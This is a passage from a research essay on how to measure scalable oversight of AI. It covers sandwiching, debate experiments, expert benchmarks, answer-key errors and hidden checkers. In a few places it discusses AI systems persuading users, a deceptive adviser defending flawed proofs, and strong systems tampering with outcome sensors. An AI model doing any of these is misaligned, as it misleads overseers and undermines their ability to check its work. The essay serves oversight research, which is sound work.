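| Single adviser | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| Reader with the whole story | 92.5 | 89 |

The language-model judges recovered (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 63% of the gap. The same calculation gives 97% for people, but it uses a doubtful value for E, 89%. That is the published figure for annotators on all the hard questions, and Khan and colleagues kept only those that every unhurried annotator had answered correctly. Those annotators score 100% on the remaining questions by construction, as GPQA's validators do on Diamond. With E at 100%, the human judges recovered 70%. New readers would probably score between 89% and 100%.

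A person with the full text remains a sound reference even when a model scores higher. In the table, the language models that read the story already beat the published human score, but every question can be answered from the story, so a reader who disagrees with a model can check the passage. A disputed GPQA answer has no such passage to check, and the specialist who adjudicates it may know less than the model. Having the text is enough only while the questions need just careful reading. Judging whether a proof in the document is valid would again require an expert.

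The overseer must not already know the text, and preferably it should not be in any model's training data. Khan and colleagues used old stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, so a model may have seen them in training. Judges without the story scored 48%, about chance, which suggests that the models of 2024 did not remember enough to help. Researchers would have to repeat this check with each new judge, or write new texts.

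Hiding the text solves the problem with U and gives a dependable way to settle answers, but it doesn't keep M low. A model that reads perfectly makes no mistakes for the overseer to correct. Debate experiments avoid this by assigning one side the wrong answer. If the judges had been told which answer a model with the story preferred and had accepted it, they might have scored about 92%, above the 88% that people reached after reading a debate. Khan and colleagues did not test this condition.

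Withholding context from overseers can also test training methods. *Automation collapse* suggests having people with extra context check some data, then training models on feedback from people without that context to see whether the models reproduce the checked answers.

### A person's intent as the standard

One commenter on *Artificial Sandwiching* also objected that debate never requires the strong model to find out the weak model's goal. He thought the interesting problem was getting a person's goal into a model that is already more competent than the person.

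Zhou and colleagues built their experiment around that problem. They defined correctness as what the user wants from a website, which no model can know better than the user, however well it programs. But the user cannot write a full specification or check the finished code. Language models played most of the roles in the experiment.

Their method divides the website into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the model offers options to select or rank, and the user can also reply that they don't care or don't know. The model summarises the answers, revises the remaining tree and moves on. The table compares three ways of producing the requirements document by the share of the target's items that the document satisfies.

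| Model writing the document | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The largest improvement Zhou and colleagues report is 54%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with ordinary conversation. But with both Gemini and Claude, ordinary conversation produced worse documents than the companies' own coding tools wrote from a one-sentence request. The deference baseline here is accepting whatever the coding tool produces, and the improvement over that baseline is 19% for Gemini and less than 4% for Claude.

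The experiment also simplifies users' intent. Each target document described a website down to its business rules, and the simulated user had it available throughout. Real users work out much of what they want by seeing options, and may change their minds. The standard for judging the website would then change during the experiment, and a model could raise its score by persuading users to want what it was going to build anyway. Researchers can reduce this risk by having people write down their requirements beforehand, but they would miss wishes that people only discover later.

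Matching the user's intent is also only part of what makes a result good. A user can tell whether a site has the booking calendar they asked for, but it still takes a programmer or a test to check whether the site stores passwords safely.

### Information and skill

The main objection to hidden-text experiments is that lacking a document differs from lacking an ability. A judge who is given the story can catch up within half an hour, but giving someone a chemistry textbook does not make them a chemist. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that better access to information is only one way a model may surpass its supervisors. Kenton and colleagues start from this objection, and their results mostly support it. Debate helped every judge except the weakest when there was an article that only the debaters could read, but it helped little or not at all when there was no such article.

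The reason may be that judges benefit mostly from the verified quotations. Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan and colleagues' experiment judges did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. More rounds of debate didn't help either, though debate is supposed to work by exposing flaws in the other side's argument. A judge without expertise can rely on a checked quotation but has nothing equivalent for a step in a derivation.

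Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other's argument. The judge had all the information it needed but could not use it. When the text is hidden from the judge, the problem is more often missing information. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in the study by Michael and colleagues, many human judges with a single adviser made mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

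There are two good replies. First, many real failures of oversight will happen because the overseer lacks information. A programmer who approves 10,000 lines of a model's code without reading them may be able to understand every line. Zhou and colleagues call the user's weakness situational because users lack time and attention as well as expertise. Second, a hidden-text experiment can rule methods out. If judges can follow every argument and still can't tell an honest adviser from a misleading one, they are unlikely to manage it when they can't follow the arguments.

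Neither reply shows that success with a hidden text is evidence of skill. Kenton and colleagues made a direct comparison possible by using two versions of GPQA. In one, debaters and judge see only the question. In the other, the debaters can also read and quote the question writer's explanation. A method that helps only in the second version is good at passing on evidence, and one that helps in both may also improve the judge's reasoning. But the explanation is only as reliable as the answer key it supports, and a debater that knows the chemistry better than the writer no longer needs it. To test skill with human overseers and a current model, researchers need questions on which specialists still do better than the model.

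## Writing harder questions with more specialised experts

Researchers who need questions that specialists still answer better than the model usually turn to more specialised writers. An expert tier is a level of difficulty defined by how specialised someone must be to answer the questions. GPQA's tier was people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the field. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath were both intended for a higher tier, and each shows how much work it takes to build one and how quickly models catch up.

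### Who writes and who checks

Nearly 1,000 contributors to HLE, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500. About 13,000 submissions stumped the leading models. Human reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields scored each of these against a rubric and sent comments to its writer. The organisers and a further round of expert reviewers then picked 2,700 questions for publication. Outsiders could report errors until 21 March 2025, and the developers also removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web, which left 2,500 questions.

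The reviewers rated questions, whereas GPQA's validators answered them without seeing the key. A graduate degree in chemistry doesn't make someone an authority on a reaction that a contributor has studied for ten years, so for many questions the writer was probably the only person involved who could have noticed a subtle mistake. Scale AI's leaderboard lists only models, so it gives no value for E. Measuring E would require a matching specialist for each question, because nobody can answer questions in dozens of subjects. Phan and colleagues write that a high score would suggest expert-level ability, but that claim rests on who wrote the questions, not on any measurement of experts.

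FrontierMath covers only mathematics and includes increasingly difficult problems. Tier 1 is roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 graduate and Tier 3 early research. Epoch AI completed the 300 problems in these tiers on 28 February 2025 and added 50 research-level problems, Tier 4, on 30 June, according to the website systems-analysis.ru. Each answer is a number or another mathematical object that a script can check, and guessing almost never works. A professor or postdoctoral researcher spent several weeks on each Tier 4 problem, according to the consultancy Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). If "several" means three weeks, the 50 problems took about three years of one person's work.

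*How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* (2025) describes Epoch AI's attempt to measure human performance on the benchmark. About 40 strong undergraduates and specialists formed eight teams at MIT, and each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems, with internet access but no AI. The organisers had chosen the advanced problems to suit the specialists taking part, but no team had specialists in all four advanced areas. The organisers also had to drop one problem because a participant had written it. In a field this narrow, people qualified to check a question have often written other questions in the same dataset.

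The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. Tier 3 problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full set, so Epoch AI reweighted the scores and got 30% for the average team and 52% for all teams together. The same reweighting gives o4-mini 37%, about twice the 19% it scored on the full set. If the method inflates the human scores by the same factor, the corrected scores are about 15% and 27%. E for Tiers 1–3 could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 52%, which is too uncertain for calculating gap recovered.

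A human study of Tier 4 would take much longer. The hardest FrontierMath problems take a researcher in the right branch several days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If two specialists each spent five days on every one of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, the study would need 410 working days of specialist time. Twenty specialists could finish in about a month, if Epoch AI could find enough whose subjects matched the problems and who had not helped to write or review them.

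### Errors in 42% of the problems

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, meaning that the statement was fatally ambiguous or that the answer key or checking script contained a mistake. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, but it was recording errors only as it came across them. Two more turned up in January 2026 when it tested GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4. One was a fault in the grader and the other was an error in the problem statement, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

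In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores. It released the revised set on 12 June. In Tiers 1–3, it had corrected 123 problems and removed 5, and in Tier 4 it had corrected 12 and removed 7. These 147 problems were 42% of the original 350. The rate was 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 38% in Tier 4, so the hardest problems were no more likely to be faulty than the rest.

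Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and does not count them by type. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a blog post by abvx, attributes many of them to lost signs, off-by-one counts and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code, but cites no source. A problem with an ambiguous statement can still have a defensible answer key, so the review found wrong keys in at most 42% of the original problems, and probably in fewer.

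Some of the problems probably seemed hard only because they contained errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all its model runs on Tiers 1–3 and found 125 of the 290 private problems that no model had ever solved. It guessed that the same models would solve fewer than 70% even with more attempts, allowed for errors in another 10%, and concluded that about a fifth of the problems were too hard for them. The later review corrected or removed 128 problems in those tiers. If many of these were the unsolved problems, that would explain why Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected set eight months after Epoch AI's analysis.

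The method of finding errors may also have made the set easier. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35.4% on the original Tier 4 (17 of 48 private problems) and 72.5% on the corrected one (29 or 30 of 41), and attributes the increase mostly to the corrections. Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4, so if GPT-5.5 did no better on the unchanged problems, it must have solved all 12 of the corrected ones but only 17 of the other 29.

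A model can reveal a wrong answer key only by finding a better answer, so an AI-assisted review will mostly find errors in problems that models can solve. Faulty problems that no model can solve are likely to stay in the set, where they are counted as genuinely difficult. The 72.5% also comes from a separate run, and a model's results vary between runs, so the corrections may not explain the whole rise.

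One advantage of FrontierMath over multiple-choice sets is that a model and a mathematician are very unlikely to arrive independently at the same long number by luck. This advantage shrinks where reviewers replaced a stored answer after seeing a model's answer.

### How long a tier stays ahead

In Epoch AI's July 2025 test, xAI's Grok 4 solved one of the 48 private Tier 4 problems (2%), though technical errors affected eight of its attempts. GPT-5 Pro then solved 13% (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and Gemini 3 Pro 19%. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026 (Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38% (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). All of these scores are on the uncorrected problems and are probably too low. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set (88%).

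Leaked answers don't seem to explain this rise. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those 28 and 50% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55% respectively. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work, so even an original problem can have a published shortcut its writer doesn't know about.

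HLE has lasted longer. When it came out in early 2025, every model scored below 10%, with o1 at about 8%. By early 2026 the top score on Scale AI's text-only leaderboard was 37.7%, give or take two points, and newer models have probably gone higher. Audits of HLE showed that wrong answer keys account for part of the remaining gap to 100%, so the gap overstates the room for oversight research unless those questions are excluded.

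| Tier | Work of writing it | Work of measuring people | Models' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | Nearly 1,000 contributors, about 13,000 questions reviewed | One specialist or more per question | Below 10% in early 2025, 37.7% a year later |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 300 problems | About 180 hours of people's time for 23 problems | Level with the average team within seven weeks of completion, 87% after 15 months |
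| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 50 problems, several weeks each | About 410 working days (estimate) | 88% after less than a year |

The seven weeks in the table run from the completion of Tiers 1–3 to 16 April 2025, the date in the name of the o4-mini version that Epoch AI tested. A model had already matched the human score on those problems by the time anyone had measured it.

A new tier is also of little use for sandwiching, because its builders aim for problems that models fail, and overseers can only draw out knowledge that a model has. Grok 4 had solved only one Tier 4 problem, so there was almost nothing to draw out. Tier 4 became useful in January 2026, when scores reached about 30%, and by June the best model got only about five problems wrong. That window lasted about five months, perhaps somewhat longer because the early scores were too low. Two specialists per problem would have had to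 start work well before it opened.

Most question sets seem to become outdated quickly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found 29 of them saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old. It defines a benchmark as saturated when its top five models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best score observed. The definition doesn't use human scores, because they are often missing or inconsistent. A benchmark can therefore keep ranking models long after the best one has overtaken the experts, so fewer benchmarks probably work for sandwiching than the 31 that had not saturated.

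Akhtar and colleagues also found that expert-written benchmarks resist saturation better, while keeping test questions private made little difference. They warn that the expert-written benchmarks and the others also differed in age. Larger benchmarks were less saturated. They also help oversight research, because a strong model makes few mistakes per hundred questions. But size is the hardest thing to achieve in an expert tier. If Tier 4 had as many problems as HLE, writing them at three weeks each would take 7,500 weeks.

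Experts keep writing new tiers of questions. For SOOHAK, 64 mathematicians wrote 439 problems without AI help, according to The Decoder's *AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution*. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on the 340 graduate and research-level problems, at 30%, and 124 of them were not solved by any model. SOOHAK may not stay difficult for long, because Gemini 3 Pro had also scored only 19% on the original Tier 4, less than a year before Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version.

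The other 99 problems in SOOHAK may be more useful for oversight. They contain contradictions or lack necessary assumptions, and a model gets credit only for pointing out the flaw. No model did so on even half of them, and longer reasoning didn't help the way it did on the solvable problems. A non-expert overseer has some chance of catching these mistakes, because noticing that a problem lacks an assumption may not require being able to solve it.

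Some tests now ask for proofs instead of numbers, which shifts the experts' work from writing questions to grading answers. Specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-written proofs for one set of research problems, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Grading a single proof usually takes half a year or more. The specialists accepted proofs whose flaws were minor and easy to fix, but some proofs were so close to that threshold that the final scores were uncertain. An experiment graded this way needs the specialists again for every new model and every new group of overseers.

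Researchers who build a tier for oversight should therefore collect E as they write the questions, by having a second specialist answer each one blind. They can also keep access to a model that scores between a third and three quarters, so that the experiment doesn't depend on how soon the next model arrives. Neither step keeps the tier difficult for new models any longer.

### Questions no single expert can answer

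As specialisms narrow, some questions become too broad for any one specialist to answer. A patient's symptoms, for example, may point to the heart, the lungs, the nerves or an infection. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose using each specialist's partial knowledge. A cardiologist may be sure that the patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient has.

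In Yin and colleagues' protocol, each of a question's K options belongs to a different specialism. They pick one of the K specialists at random and ask only whether the answer lies in that person's field. A yes identifies the correct option, while a no rules out one option and gives what the researchers call a complementary label.

Such labels are enough to estimate a model's accuracy, A. When the model is right, it never picks the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options. If the ruled-out option is an even draw from the same K − 1, the two coincide with probability 1/(K − 1). Let q be how often the model picks the ruled-out option. Then q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), and so

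A = 1 − (K − 1)q

Yin and colleagues use q for how often the model avoids the ruled-out option and write the equivalent formula A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2). If a model picks the ruled-out option 3% of the time on four-option questions, A = 1 − 3 × 0.03 = 91%.

The estimate is much less precise than an ordinary score. If the 3% comes from three questions out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, and accuracy could be from 74% to 98%. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of n ordinary answers takes n(1 + (K − 2)/A) complementary labels, which is 3.2 times as many for four options and 91% accuracy. The estimate becomes less precise with more options. On a set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, a model's estimated accuracy was 10.75% with complementary labels, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, and 19.35% with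 ordinary answers.

The design makes each wrong option equally likely to be ruled out, as long as the specialist is picked at random. This fails if specialists choose which option to reject, because they will tend to reject an obviously wrong one. Suppose a model is right on 70% of four-option questions and its mistakes usually land on tempting options. If each wrong option were equally likely to be ruled out, the model would pick the ruled-out option 10% of the time, and the formula would correctly give 70%. If the specialists instead rule out an implausible option that the model picks only 1% of the time, the formula gives 97%. A similar error occurs if nobody is available for one of the specialisms, because mistakes that land on the option that specialist would have ruled out are never counted.

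The specialists must also be right. Suppose each question has four options, and specialists wrongly say no 5% of the time when their field contains the answer but make no other mistakes. Then 1.6% of the complementary labels rule out the correct option. A model that is right on 96% of questions will pick the ruled-out option on about 2.9% of them, so the formula will put its accuracy at 91%. The 91% in the example could therefore come from a model that is right 91% of the time, or from a better model and specialists who make a few mistakes. Again, some of a model's apparent errors are mistakes by the people marking it, and that share grows as the model improves.

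Yin and colleagues have not yet tested whether specialists can provide complementary labels. They made theirs from answers they already had, even for the medical and financial sets. On GPQA, 120 such labels gave an estimated accuracy of 59.2% for a small OpenAI model, close to its 59.5% on the whole set but with a standard deviation of over nine points. This confirms the arithmetic when labels are drawn evenly. GPQA would be a poor choice for collecting labels from specialists, because all four options of a chemistry question usually fall within the same chemist's expertise. The method suits questions whose options divide by field, such as which disease a patient has or which team's component caused a software fault.

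Researchers running an oversight experiment could estimate M and T from the same labels to see whether assisted overseers do better than they would by copying the model. With a strong model, the gain over copying is a point or two, and an experiment that already needs thousands of ordinary questions would need about three times as many. The labels also don't show whether an overseer was right to change a particular answer, unless one of the two answers is the ruled-out option.

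Asking all K specialists about every question solves both problems. If one says yes and the rest say no, the panel has an answer key that no single member could have written. The panel scores 100% by construction because its own answers are the key, so measuring E would require a second panel.

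## Building question sets whose answers can be checked without experts

The people who write, validate and audit an expert answer key must know the answers, or at least enough to recognise them. A hidden checker removes that requirement. It is a mechanical test of correctness, such as a program that checks a proof line by line, that the researchers can run but the overseer cannot. The overseer judges from the argument alone, and the researchers use the checker to mark the verdict without asking anyone.

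A proof checker can confirm answers that no expert has fully understood. In 1931, Paul Erdős conjectured that if no two subsets of a set of n numbers have the same sum, the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this in 2026, and a proof checker accepted the disproof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that this result and four others from the same model are correct, but they write that mathematicians have not yet properly digested the proofs.

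If a checker replaces the experts, E is 100% minus the checker's error rate. The condition U < M < E can then hold no matter how far the model surpasses human specialists. It fails only if the model stops making mistakes or the unaided overseers do as well as the model.

### Where checkable answers come from

The strictest checkers verify mathematical proofs. For a benchmark with Epoch AI, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The checking program, Comparator, makes sure that the model has proved exactly the stated conjecture, rejects any proof that relies on extra axioms, and replays the proof in a separate environment that the model can't reach. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled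 2 of the 68 and four other models settled none.

Some answers are objects that a program can test directly. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one with 668 rows was an open problem, but a program can check a candidate just by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. The problem belongs to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of about 50 unsolved problems, each with its own checking program. In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally recorded it as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude.

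Such a program can confirm that an object exists but not that none does. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution the programs could accept. Some programs also provide only strong numerical evidence. For instance, an AI system that factors certain very large integers quickly enough has almost certainly found a new method, but its success doesn't prove that the method always works.

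Epoch AI uses both sets to find out what models can solve, without an overseer judging the answers. Neither set would work in an oversight experiment as it stands. Suppose GPT-6 Astra had written an informal argument about each of the 68 conjectures and only two were sound. An overseer who rejected all of them without reading would be right 97% of the time. Problems that models solve on some attempts and not others are more useful. The first problem AI solved in the Open Problems collection, about a kind of network called a hypergraph, was one of these. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could solve it at least some of the time. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it wasn't notable enough as mathematics, but that doesn't make it less useful for studying oversight.

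For software, the usual checker is a set of hidden tests, which the programmer doesn't see. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used them in an oversight experiment with language models as overseers. Six weaker or older models reviewed coding agents' attempts to fix reported faults in open-source projects, and could accept a fix, reject it or say they were uncertain. In one case, the agent had to make the web framework Django reject any value other than true or false in a certain query. It wrote a line that checks whether the value is in the list (True, False). This looks right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 still got through and the fix failed the hidden test.

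Reviewers who saw only the change to the code missed most such omissions. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted all nine defective fixes in a preliminary set. When Guo and colleagues gave reviewers an organised but unverified summary of what might be missing, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective fixes but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. They then tried a more realistic aid, which combined automatic code analysis with newly generated tests. On 121 fixes by GPT-5.4, the reviewers reached a verdict 89% of the time, and a third of those verdicts were wrong.

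About 74% of these fixes were defective, so a reviewer who rejected every one would have been right about 74% of the time. A reviewer who deferred to the agent and accepted every fix would have been right only about 26% of the time. When most of the work is bad, the deference baseline is too easy to beat, so researchers also need to compare overseers with a reviewer who always gives the same verdict.

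Researchers can avoid that imbalance by planting the errors themselves. Guo and colleagues took 34 correct fixes and deleted one essential piece from each, so they knew what was missing. In 15 of them, the code still ran with no outward sign of the deletion. Without help, GPT-4.1 caught 53% of these 15 and Llama caught 7%. Both caught all of them when told what to look for. The overseers could use a correct hint, but the experiment doesn't show where the hint would come from in practice. Recchia and colleagues also planted errors in their long solutions, but needed specialists to write the errors.

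Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question when it is asked. For *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) collected 242 questions from forecasting websites and generated 2,621 more from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They also made 1,000 questions that resolve by 2028. The labels still need care, because an AI search tool looked up the outcomes for the news questions, with an error rate below 5% in the researchers' tests.

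Delayed outcomes are also noisy. Suppose every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who always predicts 70% does only slightly better than one who always predicts 50% on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (0.21 against 0.25 on average, where lower is better). It takes about 165 independent questions to have an 80% chance of telling them apart. Several newer models may also have come out by the time the outcomes are known, so the overseers' recorded judgements, though still valid, may apply to a model that people no longer use.

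In 2021, Cotra suggested using hindsight in a similar way. Researchers could train one stock-picking model on human judgements and compare it with another trained on how the stocks performed over the following year. She thought this was reasonable for research but was wary of relying on outcomes to supervise much stronger systems, which might tamper with the cameras and sensors that record those outcomes.

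Unpublished experimental results would avoid the wait for answers, because a laboratory already has the measurement and the model can't have had access to it. If the result is a number, marking an answer takes no judgement. The nearest existing example is First Proof, a mathematics project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe. Its contributors supplied problems they had solved but not published. The answers were proofs in ordinary language, which only experts could check, so the project still needed 30 expert referees to grade 39 submissions.

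Optimisation tasks are graded by a score that can keep improving, not against a final answer. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives three examples. PostTrainBench tests how well AI systems refine other AI models after their initial training, ALE-bench tests how well they program engines that solve constraint problems, and AlgoTune tests how well they speed up numerical programs. In an oversight experiment, a person could choose between two programs or judge the model's claim that one is three times faster, and the researchers could run both programs to check the person's answer. But this checks only what the score measures, and a faster program may be harder to maintain.

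These examples are part of a broader proposal that Epoch AI published in May 2026. The old recipe for a reasoning benchmark was tasks in text only, which take experts a few hours, are easy to grade, and which experts do better than models. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these. The choice matters for oversight research:

- Tasks with pictures remain easy to grade, but ordinary people may be better at them than the model. Epoch AI asked models to match labelled pieces of IKEA furniture to the steps in the manual, and the best scored about 40%. People seemed able to do it in under half an hour. There is little to learn from having them supervise a model they can outperform.
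- Longer tasks, such as writing a C compiler, can keep a hidden checker, because researchers can test the finished program.
- Work that is hard to grade, such as a law review article, brings the experts back as judges.
- Tasks beyond expert ability need a mechanical checker, as open problems and optimisation tasks have.

| Source of the answer | Example | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Guo and colleagues' fixes | Oversight experiment, with models as overseers |
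| Planted errors | Guo and colleagues' deletions, Recchia and colleagues' solutions | Tests of how well models judge |
| Proof checkers and verifiers | The Erdős conjectures, FrontierMath: Open Problems | Testing what models can solve |
| Later outcomes | Paleka and colleagues' forecasts | Testing how well models forecast |
| Optimisation scores | PostTrainBench, ALE-bench | Testing models; use in oversight is only an idea |

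### A design with 100 arguments

A small experiment shows how a hidden checker fits into a sandwiching design. Overseers with some university mathematics read informal arguments and decide whether each is sound, first alone and then with help from a model.

1. Write the arguments. Choose 100 lesser-known theorems in areas that Lean's library covers well. A model writes an informal proof of each in about ten numbered steps, and a Lean version of every step. Keep an argument only if the checker accepts a proof of each step from the ones before it.
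2. Plant the errors. In 50 arguments chosen at random, change one step into a false claim, for example by dropping the condition that a number is odd. Revise the later steps so that they fit. The checker must accept a proof that the altered claim is false. Reword one step in each of the other 50 without changing its meaning, and check it again, so that signs of editing don't give the flawed arguments away.
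3. Test the model. Have it judge all 100 arguments without Lean. If it makes hardly any mistakes, write longer arguments or plant subtler errors.
4. Recruit 30 overseers. Each judges ten arguments alone and ten others with the model's help, with 20 minutes for each. Three people then judge every argument in each condition, which takes 200 hours in total. Nobody gets a proof checker or any feedback on the answers.
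5. Have overseers accept or reject each argument, name the faulty step if they reject it, and state their confidence.

The main measures come from Guo and colleagues. Catch is the share of flawed arguments that overseers reject, and over-rejection is the share of sound arguments they reject. If overseers may answer "uncertain", the researchers also need the share of arguments that overseers decide and the error rate on those. The results in the table are invented and use a majority vote of three people for each argument.

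| | Flawed arguments rejected, of 50 | Sound arguments rejected, of 50 | Correct verdicts, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided overseers | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Model alone | 30 | 5 | 75 |
| Assisted overseers | 40 | 5 | 85 |
| Someone who rejects everything | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With E at 100%, the assisted overseers recover (85 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 62.5% of the gap, while copying the model recovers 37.5%. How convincing the overseers' ten-point lead is depends on how many of the model's mistakes they corrected and how many of its correct verdicts they changed to wrong ones. Suppose they corrected 15 of its 25 mistakes and changed 5 of its correct verdicts to wrong ones. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the lead is just significant. If the split had been 14 to 6, the probability would be about 12%.

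To succeed, overseers must therefore beat copying by at least this much without over-rejecting more than the model does. This standard is demanding because they would be correcting 60% of the model's mistakes while spoiling 7% of its right verdicts, a ratio of about nine to one. In Study 1 of *Confirmation bias*, the ratio was about two to one. Researchers should also count how often overseers name the right step, since someone who rejects a flawed argument because of a sound step has reached the right verdict by luck. Guessing among ten steps would identify the flawed one only a tenth of the time.

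It's also worth testing what happens if the model misleads people. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes judging an oversight method by how much it favours an adviser who tells the truth over one who deceives. In this design, one group could get help from a model told to be honest and another from the same model told to defend every flawed argument. If overseers side with the honest model on 90% of the flawed arguments and with the deceptive one on 60%, the method favours honesty by 30 percentage points. A method that only makes people trust the model more would raise both figures without changing the difference.

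Half the arguments are flawed so that nobody can score well by always giving the same verdict, but real errors may be much rarer. If only 5% of arguments were flawed, and overseers still caught 80% of those and wrongly rejected 10% of the sound ones, about 70% of their rejections would be mistaken. Researchers should report the two rates separately so that readers can recalculate the result for other shares of flawed arguments.

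The experiment needs more questions as models get stronger. In the earlier calculation, showing that overseers could beat a model that scores 96% took roughly 2,100 questions, even with very good overseers. Models and checkers could produce that many arguments without specialists, but having one person read each argument with the model's help would still take 700 hours.

### When the checker is wrong

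Automatic checking is only as reliable as the tests it uses. Guo and colleagues took their tasks from SWE-bench, a set of reported bugs in open-source Python projects. A fix is accepted if it passes the tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix and breaks nothing else. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

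Two years later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many of the tests were still faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the model o3 could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the description. One problem described a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three.

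Those 59.4% are 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole set. If correct solutions could never pass the tests for these problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so models were probably running out of solvable problems. The true number of faulty tests may be higher, since the engineers didn't review problems that o3 solved reliably and would have missed any tests there that accept incorrect fixes.

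Even when tests are hidden from the overseer, a model can also have learned in training what will pass them. All the models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions, which they must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter name that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes.

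OpenAI recommended switching to a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. In the audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken. Models already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so by that estimate at least ten points of the score must come from broken ones.

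Some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass. For 9.4% of the set, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, while the agents put that figure at 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

In an oversight experiment, overseers are wrongly penalised for accepting a good fix if the test is too strict, or for noticing that a fix is incomplete if the test checks too little. If these flaws were as common in Guo and colleagues' 154 GPT-5.4 tasks as in SWE-bench Verified, about 25 of the tasks would have faulty tests, and as many as a quarter of the 101 "defective" fixes could be correct. This is only a rough guide, because their tasks come from SWE-bench Lite, a different subset that OpenAI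 did not audit.

The same dependence makes Guo and colleagues' best result, which they call an upper bound, hard to interpret. Two of the six reviewer models classified all 122 held-out fixes correctly when they saw the outcome of the official tests, but those tests also determined which fixes counted as defective. The result therefore mainly shows that the two models could act on a test outcome.

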